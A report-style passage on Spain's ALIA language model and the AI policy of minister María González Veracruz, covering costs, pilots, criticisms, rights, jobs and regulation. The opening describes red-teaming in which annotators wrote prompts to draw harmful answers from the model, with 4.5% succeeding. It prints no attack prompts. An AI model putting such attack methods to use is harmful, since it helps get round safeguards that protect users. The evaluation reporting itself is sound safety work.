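To test safety, BSC's annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and English. On average, 4.5% succeeded. This figure is useful for comparing versions, but DeepSeek-V3 classified which attacks had worked and had also rated the answers used in safety training. Consistent errors in its ratings could therefore affect both the training and the test. Attackers outside BSC may also find methods that its annotators did not try.

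The published bias tests cover the base model. One test describes two people and asks a question that invites a stereotype, such as which one committed a crime. If the text does not contain the answer, the model should say that it cannot tell. BSC reports that the model did "very poorly" on these ambiguous questions and leaned slightly to moderately towards the stereotype. When the text did contain the answer, most of the bias disappeared. Instruction tuning may have changed these results, and BSC is still working on a full bias evaluation of the assistant.

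### What a town hall or small firm needs to run it

A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory. Forty billion parameters take up 80 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces that to 20 gigabytes but loses some accuracy.

Each conversation also takes up memory. ALIA's published design implies about 0.2 megabytes per token, so a 32,000-token conversation, roughly the length of a short book, adds 6 gigabytes, and one of the maximum length adds 32 gigabytes. When several people use the model at once, each conversation needs its own extra memory.

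The full version of ALIA-40b does not fit on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. KikoCis, an independent user who published compressed copies as *ALIA-40b-instruct-2601-GGUF*, recommends a machine with 48 gigabytes of memory for the 4-bit version. A machine with 24 gigabytes can only fit a more heavily compressed version, at about 2 bits. A town hall could buy a workstation to run the 4-bit version and keep residents' data on its premises, but an ordinary office computer would not have enough memory. The 7-billion-parameter model is less capable, but it needs only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits and would run on many laptops.

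Renting is simpler. Opper's *ALIA 40B Instruct 2601* advertises access through a European server at 0.30 dollars per million tokens read and 0.60 per million written. If a town hall received 10,000 questions a month, and the model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 500 for each, the monthly bill would be about 9 dollars. The staff time needed to connect the model to municipal records, test it and correct its mistakes would cost far more.

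### The public-sector pilots

At ALIA's launch, the government announced two pilots: an internal chatbot to speed up work at the tax agency and a tool to help primary-care doctors detect heart failure earlier. It is unclear whether either has reached everyday use or what the pilots have achieved.

The tax agency could test its chatbot by comparing how long staff take to resolve a query, and how often the answer is wrong, with and without it. For the medical tool, the important figures are how many cases doctors catch earlier and how many healthy patients they send for unnecessary tests. BSC advises against using the ALIA assistant in critical applications without extensive testing, so a medical pilot needs especially good evidence.

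The Strategy also planned a laboratory for AI projects across central government and a voice assistant for 060, the public information line. The ministry's digital administration office was to run the laboratory, so SEDIA is not solely responsible for the results. A December 2024 notice (BOE, 2024) cited the Strategy as a reason to speed up AI adoption in central government, partly to encourage companies to do the same.

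### Objections to the programme

Some critics object to paying for a national model at all when better ones exist. BSC warns that the assistant may fail at advanced mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Unlike leading commercial models, it also cannot carry out tasks on its own, though a separate ALIA version can call other software. Supporters can reply that many public tasks, such as summarising a letter or translating a notice into Galician, don't need the best model. The text collections and test sets also remain useful to other developers if ALIA falls behind.

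The Strategy's 10.1 million euros for language models is modest by industry standards and small beside the 650 million for Kit Digital and Kit Consulting. The full cost is higher, because this figure excludes earlier grants and computing time on MareNostrum 5.

The criticism that ALIA is little used is harder to answer. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the latest assistant had 1,059 downloads in a month and the base model had 334. These counts exclude rented access and copies on other pages, and a single download can serve a whole ministry, but they are still low for a model that was supposed to become national infrastructure. The best reply would be a list of the public bodies and companies that use ALIA, with the number of people each system serves.

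The largest sums at stake are the European funds. Countries had until 31 August 2026 to meet the targets tied to their Recovery Plan money. The next day, El Español's *A Óscar López le "sobra ambición digital"* (2026) reported that the industry was pleading to be heard and that López, the minister, had not made clear how the government was using the funds. The government was also avoiding questions about Sánchez's promise of a chip factory. López defended the government's record on AI and said that Spain was certain to get an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre. Even if it does, the government would still have to publish what it has awarded and paid under each line of the Strategy to account for the money already promised to small firms.

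## Her public positions on safety, rights and innovation

González Veracruz calls the Spanish government's position on AI "techno-optimistic". She wants Spain to use more AI and to build more of its own. She also argues that strict rules help with both, because people and companies take up technology they trust. The dangers she talks about are mostly criminals misusing AI, and AI that manipulates people or treats them unfairly.

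She has made most of her statements on these subjects in speeches, and her own ministry's press office is often the only source for them. López spoke for the department in parliament, and presented its policy to the economy committee three weeks after her appointment (Congreso de los Diputados, 2024). Any record of her appearing before a committee in her present post is hard to find. From mid-October 2026 she was also a candidate, so her later statements were partly campaigning.

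### The dangers she names

She discussed risk at some length in Ángela de la Llana's interview for TRUST Lab, a cybersecurity laboratory at the Technical University of Cartagena. The interview was published on 6 March 2026, but the events she calls recent suggest she gave it in late 2025. She agreed that AI could threaten the security of people and companies, and compared it to the arrival of the internet, which also called for security measures, clear rules and cooperation between countries. She also named discrimination and manipulation as risks, and cited practices that EU law bans, such as subliminal techniques and some uses of biometric data.

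The comparison with the internet works well for fraud, where criminals pick up a new tool and defenders adapt, but less well if an AI system can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. López raised a case of that kind in May 2026, when he said that the world could not go on as it was after learning that an AI had discovered the vulnerabilities of the financial system (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026).

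In the TRUST Lab interview, González Veracruz does not discuss dangerous capabilities of that sort, people losing control of AI systems, or the most advanced models as a separate problem. The interviewer did not ask about these topics, so her silence is not evidence of her views on them.

González Veracruz said that AESIA was "fully operational" and ready to address "any doubt or risk". The agency could answer questions, but it could not fine anyone.

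López and Sánchez, rather than González Veracruz, have spoken about disinformation and children. In October 2025 López called disinformation a Trojan horse inside democracies, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Óscar López apuesta por una gobernanza digital respetuosa con los derechos* (2025). In July 2026 he sought allies in protecting minors at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, according to the ministry's *España impulsa una coalición internacional para proteger a los menores* (2026). The prime minister's office claimed that Spain was behind the EU ban on AI for sexual deepfakes. None of the three subjects comes up in González Veracruz's TRUST Lab interview, though she may well agree with López on all of them.

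Her own remedy is partly international. In a speech to G20 ministers in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, she called for global governance of AI that would include experts, companies and citizens as well as states (summarised in Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *España defiende en el G20 Sudáfrica el fortalecimiento del multilateralismo*, 2025). She pointed out that Spain had helped to lead the UN negotiations that produced a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. The obvious objection is that the panel and the dialogue can assess and discuss risks but cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous system. Spain still depends on the EU for binding rules.

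### What it would mean to extend rights

In June 2026 she spoke at the annual summit of DigitalES, the trade association for Spain's technology and telecoms companies. She argued that AI should extend rights, strengthen competitiveness and make the digital transformation more human, according to Muñoz-Gallego's (2026) summary of the speech in *González Veracruz impulsa la IA como clave para derechos y competitividad*, which mentions no specific measures.

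Extending rights is more ambitious than protecting them. A ban on social scoring protects people from something new, but it gives them nothing they lacked before. AI would extend a right if, for example, reliable translation let Galician speakers deal with any government office in Galician. Even then, it would be a right only if they could insist on it and complain when an office refused.

González Veracruz was somewhat more specific at a business forum in Madrid in March 2026, where she said AI was for better health care, research and farming and, above all, for safe digital environments. A government can provide these benefits without giving anyone a new right. At the G20 she had cited two measures on rights, the Charter of Digital Rights and its accompanying observatory. The charter dates from 2021, before she joined the government, and is not legally binding.

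Public opinion gives her argument some support. On 13 May 2026 she helped open a meeting on digital rights in Barcelona, where the organisers presented a survey of Spaniards' views on the subject. According to Ara's *77% of citizens demand more regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), nearly 70% also thought digital rights were insufficiently protected, and 95% thought children were unprotected online. Red.es, which she chairs, was one of the bodies behind the survey.

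More than half of the respondents to the same survey would prefer the development of AI applications to slow down, which is awkward for a techno-optimist like González Veracruz, much of whose job is to speed up their use. Still, 49% expected AI to have positive effects eventually, so many people seem to want the benefits at a gentler pace. She called on participants to make the meeting a "turning point", but Ara reports no response from her about the pace of development.

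### AI and jobs

On 23 October 2026, five weeks before the election, she spoke at the Murcia headquarters of UGT, one of Spain's two largest trade unions. She said AI's effect on employment was one of the great challenges of the labour market, and that addressing and regulating it was a priority. According to UGT Región de Murcia's account on Murcia.com, she cited in support the government's labour reform, the rising minimum wage and Quantix, a publicly funded centre in Murcia for designing secure chips.

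None of the three is a rule about AI. The labour reform has some bearing on it because it restricted temporary contracts. An employer who wants to replace staff with software is now more likely to have to dismiss permanent employees and compensate them, rather than let temporary contracts expire. But the reform does little for workers whose shifts are set by an algorithm, and a higher minimum wage could even encourage employers to automate some low-paid jobs. Spain already requires employers to explain their algorithms, which would have been a better example for her point.

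She used part of the speech to campaign, saying she was defending the position of the government and the Socialist party and accusing the right of offering a "chainsaw" model of cuts to rights.

In the TRUST Lab interview she had treated technology mainly as a source of jobs. She cited the Cotec Foundation, which promotes innovation, for its count of 494,000 jobs created since 2013 in Spain's most technological sectors. She offered training, including free courses run with professional associations, for people at risk of being left behind. The Cotec figure leaves out jobs lost in other sectors, so it doesn't show whether technology has created more jobs than it has destroyed. She may have grown more worried about jobs over the following year, or chosen her theme to suit a union audience a few weeks before an election.

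### The case that rules help companies compete

González Veracruz said in June 2026, as she closed Spain's first regulatory sandbox, that "regulation is not a brake on innovation" but a lever for competitiveness and confidence (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox*, 2026).

At the G20, González Veracruz said that Spain must protect personal data and intellectual property if it wants the public and the economy to trust AI. In the TRUST Lab interview, she also described legal certainty as key to economic development. On this view, companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires.

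*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, makes González Veracruz's point in almost the same words, calling regulation the foundation of innovation. It starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee, and hard to change by the time they are clear. The paper presents the EU AI Act as a way out, because the Act sets limits early and leaves room to experiment. This is a good argument for regulating early, but it would take figures to show whether firms under such rules go on to outsell their rivals.

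The trust premise is plausible but incomplete. The Barcelona survey shows that people want more rules, but not that they would use AI more once the rules exist. Customers may also care more about price.

González Veracruz promised companies legal certainty, but they will not have it until the rules are finished. Over the past year, the EU postponed the high-risk duties at the last moment and Spain's own bill lapsed. Firms that had prepared on time paid for compliance work more than a year earlier than they needed to. She could fairly answer that the delays are a reason to finish the rules rather than drop them.

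She also treats the sandbox as proof that it is possible "to innovate while we regulate". It is useful evidence that some companies can work towards the rules with officials' help. But these companies volunteered, and the high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone. To show that the rules made the companies more competitive, the government would need to compare their sales and costs over time with those of similar firms outside the programme.

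Industry complains mostly about cost. In DigitalES's *Public policies and investment at the Digital Summit Latam* (2026), the association's chief executive, Miguel Sánchez Galindo, calls for regulatory and fiscal reform to make investment in digital infrastructure viable, though he was not speaking about the AI Act in particular. Much of the cost of complying with the Act is the same for a firm with ten customers as for one with ten thousand, so it burdens small companies most. González Veracruz's best answer is free help through sandboxes, as long as there are enough places.

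López has answered the calls for deregulation more directly. In La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges Europe to lead its own AI model* (2025), he defends a European alternative to the American and Chinese models, one that guarantees digital rights and the protection of minors. He has also pointed to OpenAI's decision to open an office in Spain, according to Digital Watch's *Spanish minister says AI regulation boosts competitiveness and trust*. The decision suggests that regulation did not deter the company, but it is not evidence that regulation attracted it, since the EU AI Act applies equally in the other 26 member states.

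The American version of the objection is that European rules are protectionism aimed at US technology companies. In March 2025, González Veracruz responded that Europe should apply the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, "bravely", European Newsroom reported. This did not answer the charge of protectionism. A better reply is that the law's strictest duties depend on how many users a platform has in the EU, and that they cover Chinese and European companies as well as American ones.

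### Technological sovereignty

In the TRUST Lab interview, she said that Spain, like most of its European partners, has traditionally depended on foreign suppliers for key security technology. She wants more autonomy and sees public investment as the way to get it.

In May 2026 she called a quantum computer in Barcelona a clear case of well-directed public investment speeding up innovation. The state had put 22 million euros into the project, and the machine had just received a processor with 35 qubits, the basic units of quantum computing. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno amplía la capacidad del ordenador cuántico del BSC* (2026) describes the technology as entirely European and reports that 45 projects have used close to 4,000 hours of computing time.

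The machine has had real use, at about 90 hours a project, and has led to several scientific articles. But it has only 35 qubits, few enough for an ordinary supercomputer to simulate exactly by storing 2^35 (about 34 billion) numbers in roughly 550 gigabytes of memory. The machine is therefore good for training people and trying out methods, but it does not yet give Spain computing power that it would otherwise have to buy abroad.

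She applies the same idea to language. In Andorra in October 2025, she said that "technological sovereignty cannot be understood without linguistic sovereignty", according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *María González Veracruz defends in Andorra* (2025). Earlier that month, she had proposed opening ALIA to other Spanish-speaking countries. She said that the countries where Spanish is official have almost 500 million people in total, and that working with them would enrich the model's language and culture.

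A model can work very well in Spanish and still depend on other countries for almost everything else. ALIA's assistant was trained partly on the output of a Chinese model, and it runs on processors designed abroad. The case for sovereignty is stronger if sovereignty means having a fallback. A country that can train its own model keeps the engineers who know how, and has an alternative if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws. González Veracruz spoke of "greater technological autonomy", which fits this more modest meaning.

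### From 2025 to 2026

Her basic message has barely changed. At the G20 in September 2025, she said she wanted to turn AI into a vehicle for innovation, competitiveness and social cohesion while limiting its risks, and she used nearly the same sentence in the interview published the following March.

Her emphasis changed over time. In autumn 2025 she spoke mostly about the UN, cooperation between countries and the Spanish language. By March 2026 she was talking more about small Spanish firms and sounded more confident. She said Spain aimed to be world champion in ethical AI, though she didn't say how to measure success, and that time had "proved us right" about an idea that was once open to dispute. In June she defended regulation to companies, and in October she called for more of it in front of a union. Each theme suited its audience, so these differences are weak evidence that her own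 views changed.

### Promises that can be checked

She made her most precise promise in the same March speech. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno invertirá 40 millones de euros* (2026), Red.es will pay business associations and technology centres to develop at least 30 uses of AI for start-ups and small firms, and to turn them into at least 15 general models that other firms can adapt. The partners must cover at least 20% of each project's budget, so the projects should be worth at least 50 million euros in total if Red.es spends all 40 million. Each agreement can receive up to 12 million, so as few as four could use up the money.

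| What she announced or proposed | Evidence that would show it kept |
|---|---|
| 30 uses of AI and 15 reusable models for small firms (March 2026) | Signed agreements, models that firms can obtain, and a count of firms still using them a year later |
| A chip-design centre in Murcia, Quantix, with an expected economic impact of €793 million over five years (interview published in March 2026) | A working site, staff on the payroll, and chip designs that customers have bought |
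| ALIA opened to other Spanish-speaking countries (October 2025) | Agreements with those countries, and their texts in the training data |
| A UN "AI for Humanity Lab" in Valencia, which Sánchez had announced, with €3 million from Spain (September 2025) | An open laboratory with staff, a budget and published work |

The Quantix forecast deserves the most caution. The expected impact is about 20 times the investment, which consists of 19.6 million euros from the state and another 20 million from companies. Such forecasts usually include spending by suppliers and employees, which is hard to trace to one project. The number of engineers the centre employs and their pay would be easier to verify.
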